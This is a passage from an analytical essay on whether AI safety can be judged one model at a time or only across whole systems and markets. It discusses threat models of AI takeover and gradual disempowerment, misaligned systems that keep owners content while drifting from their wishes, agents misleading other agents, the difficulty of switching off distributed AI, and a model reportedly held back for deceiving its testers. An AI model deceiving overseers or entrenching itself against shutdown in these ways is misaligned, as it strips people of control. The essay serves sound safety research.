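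### Whether context excuses the developer

Many failures do start with a flaw in the model. Williams and Yampolskiy describe image classifiers that mislabel a picture after someone changes a single pixel, which is a defect in any setting. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model itself had disobeyed and deceived. If every harm also has many causes outside the model, a developer can always blame one of them. Leveson's slogan that "blame is the enemy of safety" could make this even easier. It also conflicts with one advantage of evaluating a single system, which is that everyone knows who decided to release the product.

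In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way do not help. This is right, but it contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor less than one would expect from the title, because the place to assess safety can differ from the place to make repairs. For example, an engineer has to examine the whole plant to find out that a valve is dangerous, but may then replace only the valve.

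Leveson makes the same separation. She adopts a rule from the injury researcher William Haddon, who held that countermeasures should give priority to the factors that are easiest to change, that one has the most control over, and whose change would prevent large classes of accidents, regardless of which cause was most important. Under that rule, the developer of a widely used model will often have to act first, however many others contributed. Leveson dislikes blame but still assigns responsibility, since every constraint in her scheme needs somebody with the duty and the authority to enforce it. Considering context can even add to a developer's duties. Carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, including uses that the contract forbids, and a chatbot's developer could likewise have to plan for users who talk to it for so long that its safety training becomes less effective.

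The worry about excuses is still fair in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor believe developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful use, but they admit the law has no way to make them do so. They also suspect that people hold on to the idea of a safe model partly because it would make liability simple.

They also concede a good deal to the other side, and neither they nor Leveson gives a reason to stop testing models. Some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they want the model to refuse to produce it. They think studying the model makes sense for wrong answers to legal or medical questions. They regard their argument as weaker for accidents and bias than for misuse, and they do not call adversarial testing useless. Leveson likewise writes that many losses still result from component failures, and she presents her approach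 as an extension of the old methods.

A more serious difficulty for Leveson's approach is that it requires someone who can enforce limits on the whole system. Shell could do so because it ran the Moerdijk plant, and Waymo can because it runs its fleet. If the cars of four companies had filled San Francisco's streets that evening, each company could have limited only its own cars. Leveson's scheme would give the task of limiting the total to a regulator, but the regulator in this case had to wait until the end of January to learn how often one company's cars had stopped.

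## The case that shared processes are the danger

A regulator can limit what several companies do together only if it has authority over all of them. Some researchers doubt that anyone will have that authority over rival firms or rival states. They see the danger in processes that many actors sustain together and none can stop alone.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

People who write about AI risk often divide it into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes. They added a third category, *structural risk*, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and relations of the people around it.

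Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914. Because of interlocking timetables, a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to start and widen a war that many attribute to defensive decisions and uncertainty, even though the railways were running exactly as intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

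Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest testing whether a risk is structural by imagining that one person or company had behaved differently. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

AI could make nuclear war more likely. If it enabled one state to track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and in a crisis it would feel pressure to escalate first. A resulting war need not involve any AI weapons. Nobody has observed this, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves say its plausibility remains to be seen.

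The other main case is a real one. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. By the paper's own test, this is a mixed case. The death was not purely structural, because a different decision by a few engineers would have prevented it, but anyone who replaced those engineers would have faced the same pressure.

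### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that structural risks could include human extinction. A *robust agent-agnostic process* continues when someone disturbs it, and it matters little who carries out which step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others continue and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one member away may find it easier to persuade the whole group not to go.

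Critch's main story, the "production web", begins when competing companies sell software that analyzes a firm's cash flows, communications and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work. Firms that automate less fall behind, so they automate more too. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Once robotic factories join them, the group can operate without any outside company. One firm in the group then develops software that does engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years nearly all the human staff have left, with generous severance pay.

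Next, oversight fails. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Goods become abundant and cheap, which makes it hard to bring a case under competition law, because the law is based on whether consumers are better off. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' well-defended facilities for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

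Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. The ending stays the same because competitors keep replacing slower ways of producing things, no matter who is using them. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as giving each AI system the right preferences.

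An author can make every version of a story end the same way, so evidence that the outcome is robust has to come from how real competition works. The early steps have ordinary precedents, since firms do adopt tools that save money and copy successful rivals. But a reviewer who ranks the post among the most important on the subject doubts that firms always adopt the most efficient option. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. Critch also cites policy research that found historical races to the top on safety as well as races to the bottom. The later steps, from the self-sufficient group of companies onwards, are conjecture.

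### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, asked Critch at what point the shareholders stop getting anything. He argued that an AI that really served its company's owners would automate, trade and invest as much as its competitors did, but would also tell the board where things were heading and help it look for a way out. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure them as it did to supply the factories with electricity. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story are misaligned with their owners. Critch's text supports this reading, because it describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters tuned for productive business practices.

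In response, Critch described how the same thing could happen with a loyal automated chief executive. At first it meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board does the same while wishing the others would stop. Christiano still called this misalignment, because an AI that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they really want is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

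For controllable systems, the second version matters more than the first. Each board can still restrain its own company, but a board that does so alone will lose business. Whether to call the AI aligned is partly a dispute about words, and the more substantial disagreement is about how much a company loses by continuing to care about people.

Christiano thinks the cost is tiny. Suppose that everyone else saves and reinvests 99% of their income, while one actor saves 95% and spends the rest on human needs. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, then by the time the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, the careful actor's share will have shrunk to this fraction of its original size:

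10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

Christiano put the loss at about half rather than a third, but either is small compared with such an enormous expansion. Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought the danger would come early, when a more ruthless group could gain advantages that are each too small to alarm a regulator but add up.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the exchange, pointed out that a handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power. If their AI advisers are honest, these governments will learn that unregulated competition could kill everyone, including them, and there are few enough of them to strike a deal. Shulman expected them to avoid this danger as they have avoided nuclear war, rather than handle it as they have handled climate change. That seems right for a sudden and obviously fatal danger,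 but it is less reassuring for one that slightly reduces each country's influence every year. His argument also depends on the advisers telling the truth, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 partly because the model had tried to deceive its testers.

### Failures among many agents

Nobody can test the production web, because it involves the whole economy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes smaller mechanisms that researchers can study. It distinguishes three types of failure by what the agents want and what people want from them. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to act together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a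 shared fishery. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Miscoordination can occur even when every agent follows sensible rules. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, which tell drivers to pull over to opposite sides of the road for an ambulance. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion, however, may get worse as agents become more capable, because those problems stem from the agents' goals.

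Aligning each agent with its own user is not enough. Two companies fishing the same stock can each have a perfectly loyal agent, and the agents may deplete the stock faster than the companies would have on their own. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also help people find compromises, mediate disputes, and monitor compliance with agreements. That supports part of Christiano's case, but they consider it far from guaranteed that people who delegate to AI will cooperate more.

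The report also lists seven risk factors, which can lead to any of the three types of failure:

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hold private information, which can lead to deception, failed bargains or conflict |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents, or in how they connect, greatly changes what the whole group does |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour agents with undesirable traits |
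| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another, which can create feedback loops and unpredictability |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or they bind themselves to threats they should not carry out |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems together acquire abilities or goals that none of them has alone |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers can combine several systems, or one compromised agent can spread the damage to others |

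The San Francisco jam doesn't fit any of the three types of failure especially well, because the cars were neither pursuing rival goals nor trying to accomplish something together. It better fits the second risk factor, network effects, which in the report include correlated failures among similar systems. The report also notes that some risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, whatever their objectives.

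Several of the report's examples are real events, such as the 2010 flash crash in American financial markets and the effect of pricing algorithms on German petrol stations, and others are experiments. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that a later study by Anthropic found all three types of failure among agents running its model Claude. The mechanisms are therefore real, but Hammond and colleagues chose concrete examples "at a more modest scale" than the catastrophes that Critch and others imagine, so their evidence does not show that these failures can grow to that size.

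### The fishing fleet

The essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, November 2026) illustrates selection pressure with a fleet of a hundred fishing boats. When a radio warning about whales reaches the boats as they leave harbour, ninety turn back and ten carry on. By the afternoon only the ten have a catch, and Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. They expect AI agents to face the same problem with no equivalent of a harbourmaster, fines or reputations, and agents that respect human values may lose to agents that do not.

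Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose joint behaviour remains unpredictable even when each agent is aligned separately. They give two reasons to expect such swarms. Agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group, and no real environment will contain only aligned agents. The fleet story supports the second reason much better than the first. If all hundred boats had obeyed the warning, the whales would have been safe and no captain would have gained an advantage by ignoring it. An advocate of single-system evaluation could therefore conclude that the solution is better captains for the ten boats that disobeyed.

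Nobody can ensure that every agent is aligned, because some developers will decline to align their agents and some users will remove the safeguards. The paper therefore calls for as much effort on the rules and incentives that govern how agents interact as on training the agents, which it still describes as essential. It probably overstates how lawless those interactions are. Agents act for people and companies, and courts can fine an owner if somebody can trace the harm to the owner's agent.

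*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people escape constant strife by giving up some freedom to a sovereign. Baronchelli expects several sovereigns instead. A few platforms would govern their own agents tightly, but nobody could settle disputes between platforms over, say, the prices their agents negotiate or the job applicants they shortlist. Baronchelli writes that the question of whether a single model behaves well still matters but is "the wrong size" for such a world.

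### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no agent seeks power and AI ability never leaps suddenly.

The argument starts with two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly serve people fairly well. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also influence them just by being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the harm it can do. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

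If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too. A strike achieves little when software can replace the strikers, and consumers without wages have little to spend. AI systems may also act on harmful incentives more effectively than people did, for example by finding more addictive forms of entertainment.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to protect people from the economy, or culture to restrain the state, can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Its citizens now depend on it, and it has less reason to listen to them because it no longer depends on them for money.

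There is some evidence for this step from *rentier states*, which live on oil revenue or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But there are exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in where a state's money comes from.

The decisive step, people becoming unnecessary, had not shown up in the overall economic figures when the paper appeared. The paper reports that labour's share of American national income had stayed at around 60% for more than a century, and that consumer spending made up about 70% of the economy. However, these figures might give little warning, because in the paper's simplified model wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore fit both this theory and the view that AI will go on complementing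 human work.

The outcomes range from relative to absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the absolute case, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run activities outbid them.

### An off switch that nobody can afford to use

Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". This could happen even if every system also kept a working off switch, as an invented example shows.

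Suppose 100 clerks in a benefits office each decide ten claims a day. The office installs an AI system that handles all 1,000 claims, then cuts its staff to ten over several years. The system is controllable in that anyone with the right authority can switch it off in a minute. But the ten remaining clerks can decide only 100 claims a day, so after a shutdown the backlog grows by 900 a day. If hiring and training replacements takes six months, or about 125 working days, more than 110,000 people will be waiting for a decision.

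A sensible director will therefore switch the system off only for a very serious fault. For a mild one, such as a slight tendency to refuse valid claims, keeping the system on does less harm than switching it off, and that remains true in later years. Each decision to cut staff may have been just as reasonable.

The problem grows when other organisations do the same. An office that keeps 90 spare clerks looks wasteful next to offices that don't. Fewer people train as clerks because they expect AI to take over the job, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Eventually there may be no trained clerks to hire. If the banks that pay the benefits and the courts that hear the appeals also rely on AI, no office can return to manual work by itself. A government could order all of them to switch at once, but its citizens would have to go months without payments. In one version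 of Critch's story, governments can't shut the companies down without fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them, but in the benefits office example, returning to manual work is hard even if nobody resists.

San Francisco is far from losing the off switch. When Waymo paused its service in November 2026, the city still had buses, human taxi drivers and private cars. The loss of the off switch is so far an argument about what would happen if people removed such alternatives. Finding out how far they are doing so requires studying particular institutions and skills.

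### Accumulative risk

The slow changes in *Gradual Disempowerment* can end in a society that functions smoothly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead describes *accumulative* scenarios, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the more usual *decisive* scenarios, by contrast, one extremely capable system causes the catastrophe abruptly.

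Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance has taught people to censor themselves. Even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet, and criminals have hijacked many of these devices to attack power grids and communication networks. None of this is fatal by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

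Many parts of the scenario have precedents, but their combination is imaginary. The scenario is also a weaker example of harm from controllable systems than the benefits office, because a deliberate attack triggers it. The controllable systems make society more fragile, so an attack it would once have survived becomes fatal.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more closely connected, as the rapid spread of disruption from COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic also showed that a connected world can recover from a severe shock. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that recognising the complexity allows more targeted monitoring of critical thresholds, but does not specify those thresholds and acknowledges that the monitoring systems need significant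 development. Until someone finds such thresholds, it will be hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one with many separate problems.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual and accumulative loss of control as a single type of risk and concludes that much of the work of managing it has to happen downstream of the AI systems, in how society adopts them and whether people's needs are met. That conclusion is fair for both, but their warning signs differ. Accumulative collapse would show up as declining resilience, such as blackouts that last longer each time. Disempowerment would show up in who earns the income and makes the decisions, and it could happen without any blackouts.

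*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the two scenarios, points out another weakness: both assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. This seems a bigger problem for accumulative risk, because AI depends on chip factories, data centres and international trade, which a society that is falling apart might not be able to keep running. In the gradual scenario, by contrast, the economy can thrive throughout.

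### Whether slow change leaves time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of models, also reject the idea that AI will quickly make people unnecessary. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the adoption of those methods. Companies have to turn the methods into products, workers have to learn to use the products, and organisations have to change their procedures. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the layout of production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which gives institutions time to adapt. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

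They think the slow harms of inequality, eroding trust and concentrated power deserve more attention than a sudden takeover by machines. They compare this shift in emphasis to Kasirzadeh's distinction, but don't expect such harms to be existential.

The objection that adoption will be slow works well against the production web scenario, in which automation spreads through nearly every industry and replaces almost all the workers at the leading firms within a few years. It works less well against the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which allows for gradual change. More time helps only if people with the power to act still have a reason to do so, and they argue that this reason weakens as institutions need people less. In the benefits office, a slower change might even be harder to notice.

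The claim about supervision is a stronger objection. If organisations still need people to direct and check AI, then people keep the kind of influence that the theory predicts they will lose. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely, so that companies with strict human oversight will lose to those without it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether competition favours companies that keep strict human oversight.

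Driverless cars provide evidence that competition can both weaken safety and reward it. Competition contributed to Uber's decision to turn off an emergency brake. But Uber later gave up its self-driving project, while Waymo, whose cars were cautious enough to ask for confirmation at dark traffic signals, grew to a fleet of thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor see the industry as an example of a market that rewards safety. The market can do this because a crash happens at a known time and place and involves an identifiable company, so customers and regulators know whom to avoid or punish. By contrast, when a thousand employers each train fewer junior staff, each saves money, and there is no accident to trace to any of them.

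## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Engineers say that a property *composes* if the whole has it whenever every part does. Being free of lead composes, because a machine made of lead-free parts contains no lead, but being light enough to carry does not, because many light parts can make a heavy machine. Safety does not compose either, because decisions that are harmless one by one, such as each employer's choice to train fewer juniors, can add up to a harm. Evaluating single systems therefore cannot establish that a whole network is safe.

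### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that combining safe parts does not always produce a safe whole. It describes an AI agent by its capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a database, and by rules for getting from some capabilities to others.

The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is every capability an agent can reach by starting from A. One finds it by applying every rule whose preconditions are all in the set, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. In Spera's example, a travel-booking agent starts out able to understand a request and look up the customer's profile. Understanding the request lets it search for flights and hotels and check visa requirements. The two searches and the profile together let it find the best price, and the price and the visa check let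 it book a flight. After five rounds it has all twelve capabilities in the example.

Suppose one capability, f, is forbidden. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure does not contain f. The proof needs only two other capabilities, u1 and u2, and the rule that u1 and u2 together yield f. One agent has u1 and another has u2.

cl({u1}) = {u1}

cl({u2}) = {u2}

cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}

Each agent alone is safe because it lacks one of the rule's preconditions and cannot reach f. Together they have both preconditions and can reach it. In a hospital, u1 might be reading patients' records and u2 sending files to outside suppliers. An agent that can only read the records cannot leak them, and an agent that can only send files has no records to send.

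This cannot happen if every rule has just one precondition. Any route to f then traces back through a chain of single capabilities to one that some agent had at the start. That agent could have reached f alone, so it would have failed its own test. When a rule has several preconditions, f can depend on starting capabilities held by different agents. Testing agents in pairs doesn't solve the problem. If f needs ten capabilities and ten agents have a different one each, every group of nine passes.

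Spera examined 900 records of tasks that require several software tools and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, a collection of records of agents calling online services, and 36.5% in TaskBench, whose tasks come with a map of which tools depend on which. An automated procedure did most of the counting for ToolBench. Two people checked a tenth of those records by hand and largely agreed with each other, but Spera acknowledges that the procedure may still overcount or undercount dependencies. Spera still planned to repeat the analysis on two other collections.

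Most joint dependencies are harmless, like needing both a price and a visa check to book a flight. The 42.6% shows that the theorem's condition is common, but Spera says explicitly that it does not show that any safety incident occurred. Spera also grants that the mathematics is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how an intruder can combine several modest permissions into a powerful one. The theorem means that a company that has tested each of its agents separately cannot infer that the group is safe, but it gives no reason to think that harm is likely.

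Better component design can repair the failure in some cases, so Spera's further claim that it cannot is slightly too strong. If the hospital lets none of its agents send files outside, and none can acquire that ability, no combination of them can leak records in this way. Testing each agent for that one ability would be enough. However, the hospital would lose a useful function, and it would have to know in advance that the combination is dangerous.

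Testing a known group is easy in this model. The tester pools the agents' capabilities and computes a single closure, which takes a computer little time. This is harder in practice because the tester must know all the rules and see every agent's capabilities, including those of agents that belong to other companies.

The model assumes that agents in a group can combine all their capabilities, but real agents can do this only if someone has connected them. It also implies that removing a capability never makes a system more dangerous, but removing a car's brakes does. Under the model, a fleet is exactly as safe as a single car, because a thousand identical cars have the same capabilities as one. The model therefore cannot account for the robotaxi queue, which depended on the number of cars.

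### A shortcut that slows everyone down

A result about road traffic does take numbers into account, and it involves no forbidden capability. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's journey longer. Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated his paper as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. Easley and Kleinberg (2012) give a version with rounder numbers in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*.

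Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination, through either town A or town B. Each route has one narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and one wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B.

1. At first the drivers split evenly, because if one route had more drivers it would be slower and some would switch. With 2,000 on each route, every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.
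2. The city then opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to try it takes the narrow road to A, the shortcut to B and the other narrow road to the destination. That trip takes about 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes.
3. Other drivers follow. Even if all 4,000 take the narrow road to A, it takes 4,000/100 = 40 minutes, while the wide road to B takes 45. Since B is now zero minutes from A, every driver does better to set out for A, whatever the others do.
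4. At A they face the same choice again. The shortcut and the second narrow road take at most 40 minutes, and the wide road takes 45, so everyone uses the shortcut.
5. All 4,000 drivers are now on both narrow roads, and every trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes.
6. Nobody can do better alone, because a driver who returns to either of the old routes needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

Everyone loses 15 minutes, although no road is defective and every driver chose sensibly. Inspecting the shortcut alone would not reveal this delay, because the shortcut itself is excellent.

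Whether a new road does harm depends on how much traffic there is. The formulas in Braess's original example, which uses arbitrary units, give these travel times:

| Amount of traffic | Without the new road | With the new road |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 52 |
| 6 | 83 | 92 |
| 20 | 160 | 160 |

The road helps in light traffic and goes unused in very heavy traffic. It does harm only at levels in between, so a planner who tested it in light traffic would approve it.

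The harm is also limited. When travel times rise linearly with traffic, as in both examples, a new road can increase total travel time by at most a third. The paradox is therefore a poor model of a catastrophe, but it shows that improving one part of a network can make the whole network worse.

Braess's paradox arises only where the users of a network act independently and do not cooperate, according to Nagurney (2020). A dispatcher who could direct all 4,000 drivers would send half of them along each of the old routes and get everyone there in 65 minutes. Braess also pointed out that central control can benefit even drivers who think they know a better way. A single company that ran every car in a city could avoid the paradox, but a mistake in its routing software would affect all the cars at once.

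### When safety does compose

Aircraft makers combine parts from many suppliers, and their products are mostly safe. One method for building a safe whole from safe parts is the *assume-guarantee contract*, which *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) defines as a pair of statements about a component. The *assumptions* are what the component's designer expects of everything around it, and the *guarantees* are what the component must do as long as the assumptions hold.

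Suppose a hospital laboratory guarantees results within an hour if it receives at most 100 orders an hour. Ten wards each use an AI agent to order tests, and each agent guarantees that it will send at most ten orders an hour. Together they send at most 100, so the laboratory's guarantee holds. If an eleventh ward wants to add an agent with the same limit, the total could reach 110. An engineer can find this problem before any patient waits by adding up the limits, but not by testing any single agent.

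Contracts can also prevent the leak of patients' records. The agent that reads the records would guarantee never to put identifiable data where the other agent can pick it up, and the agent that sends files would assume that everything it picks up is fit to send. The combined system is then safe, provided that somebody has written down the assumption. Spera points out that the method checks a fixed arrangement of parts against a property chosen beforehand, but a group of AI agents may keep acquiring new tools.

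Contracts also let engineers replace a part with any other that meets the same contract or a stricter one, without checking the rest of the system again. Engineers can automate much of the bookkeeping, too. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes Pacti, a program that works out the contract of a whole system from the contracts of its subsystems.

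As Incer Romeo writes, the theory assumes that engineers have already modelled all the relevant behaviour of the system. That is reasonable for a voltage amplifier, but much less so for people, who do not have specifications, or for devices that somebody else will connect next year. In a flu outbreak, doctors may telephone extra orders to the laboratory, and another department may buy scheduling software that orders tests automatically. No contract covered the doctors or the software, so neither has broken one, but the laboratory now receives more than 100 orders an hour.

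In the classical theory, a contract guarantees nothing if its assumption fails even slightly, so the hospital cannot conclude that results will take just a little longer. An assumption can also become false without anyone noticing, as happened when the catalyst changed at Shell's Moerdijk plant.

### Contracts for AI agents

Several groups are trying to apply contracts to agents built on language models. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks, in which each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. In its example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the home's rules. The second checks that the robot is certified for the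 current state of the building, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements and limits the force of its arm.

This design handles some of the uncertainty about people by checking instead of assuming. If a resident steps into the corridor, the robot waits. But waiting is a good fallback only if it doesn't harm anyone else, and the stationary cars in San Francisco show that it can cause such harm.

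Since a language model may respond to the same instruction with different plans, the guarantees can only hold with some probability. If the three layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, and the robot is safe whenever all three do, then

probability that the robot is safe ≥ p1 + p2 + p3 − 2.

If each layer keeps its guarantee 99% of the time, the robot is safe at least 97% of the time, whether or not the layers fail independently. The bound is much weaker for large groups. For 100 parts that each keep their guarantee 99% of the time, it falls to zero. Even if the parts fail independently, all 100 will keep their guarantees only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To guarantee 99% for the whole, each part would have to reach 99.99%.

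Several layers may also run on the same language model and therefore fail together. The bound still holds. If all three layers failed in exactly the same cases, the robot would be safe 99% of the time, which is better than 97%, but no layer could catch another's mistakes.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a sound way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents, and that an operator who replaces the model has to estimate them all again. They would like guarantees that weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong, but that requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, which is also missing. Their design also covers only a single agent. When there are several, one can mislead another with messages that are each harmless, and none of the three layers checks for that. They call the extension to many agents the most important unfinished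 work in their field.

Two other proposals avoid part of the modelling problem by checking only what an agent does through its tools. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), software checks a mathematical proof that an operation respects the agreed limits before the operation runs, so nobody needs a model of the agent's reasoning. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) checks whole sequences of tool calls against rules. In four sets of tests, it did about as well as guards that use AI models and was far faster. It leaves contracts that span several agents to future work. These methods could keep each ward's agent to ten orders an hour, however it reasons, but they could do nothing about the doctors' telephone calls, which do not pass through the agents' tools.

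### Stopping a part and stopping the process

Controllable parts do not guarantee a controllable whole either. In the traffic example, each of the 4,000 drivers can brake, turn round or go home, but no driver can end the jam alone.

Even a large operator may be unable to save its own cars time by ending the jam. Suppose a company owns 1,000 of the cars and sends half of them along each of the old routes. Each narrow road then carries 3,500 cars and takes 35 minutes. The company's cars still need 35 + 45 = 80 minutes, while the other 3,000 drivers now need only 70. The company has full control of its fleet and has reduced the jam, but it has gained nothing, and any one of its cars would save ten minutes by going back to the shortcut. If the company had fewer than 1,000 cars and split them the same way, their trips would take longer than before.

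In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the distinction between part and whole to the idea that people can always switch off a dangerous AI system. They accept that this often works, for instance when a model runs on known computers and an operator can cut off its access. But when many copies run at once and feed other automated processes, stopping one copy stops the wider activity only if the rest depend on it or somebody can interrupt them too.

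Suppose ten agents that handle insurance claims have begun to refuse valid ones. If they work in a chain, each passing its results to the next, stopping any one stops the refusals. If they work side by side and take claims from a shared queue, the other nine take over the work of any agent that stops. When a different insurer's contractor runs each of these agents, every contractor has a working off switch, but the refusals end only when all ten use theirs. Critch's robust processes, which continue no matter who drops out, have this side-by-side structure.

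A shutdown can also come too late. If the agents have already sent 5,000 refusal letters, turning the agents off does not withdraw them, and other software may have acted on the letters, for example by cancelling a hospital appointment. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether people can see the harmful activity, trace its source, find someone with the authority to stop it, and isolate the parts involved while keeping essential services running. They offer no way to combine the answers into a measurement, so the questions can guide an assessment but are not enough to determine whether a given network is controllable.

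They do not consider such networks inherently uncontrollable. Operators can build boundaries between parts of the network, agree in advance who may order a joint shutdown, and rehearse the shutdown. Automatic limits can respond to a warning sign before anyone understands its cause. For the ten insurance agents, a single off switch on the shared queue would be enough if all the contractors accepted it.

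A chain is easy to stop because everything depends on each link, but that dependence may also make an operator hesitate to stop it, as in the benefits office that had let its clerks go. Spare copies of the system would keep the claims moving, but they would also continue the refusals. A useful backup has to provide the same service by a different process, such as keeping a few trained people who decide claims by hand.

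## Connected devices and power grids

Power grid operators also keep spare generation ready, so that when one power station fails, others can replace its output. This reserve is large enough for the failures that planners expect, but the combined effect of many small devices reacting in the same way can exceed it. There is unusually good evidence on whether a grid then absorbs the shock or makes it worse, because operators record what happens second by second.

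### Solar panels with one threshold

Europe's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz) when supply and demand balance. The frequency rises when generators feed in more power than customers use and falls when they feed in less. Until 2011, German solar installations had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This rule makes sense for a single installation, because switching it off removes a little of the excess power.

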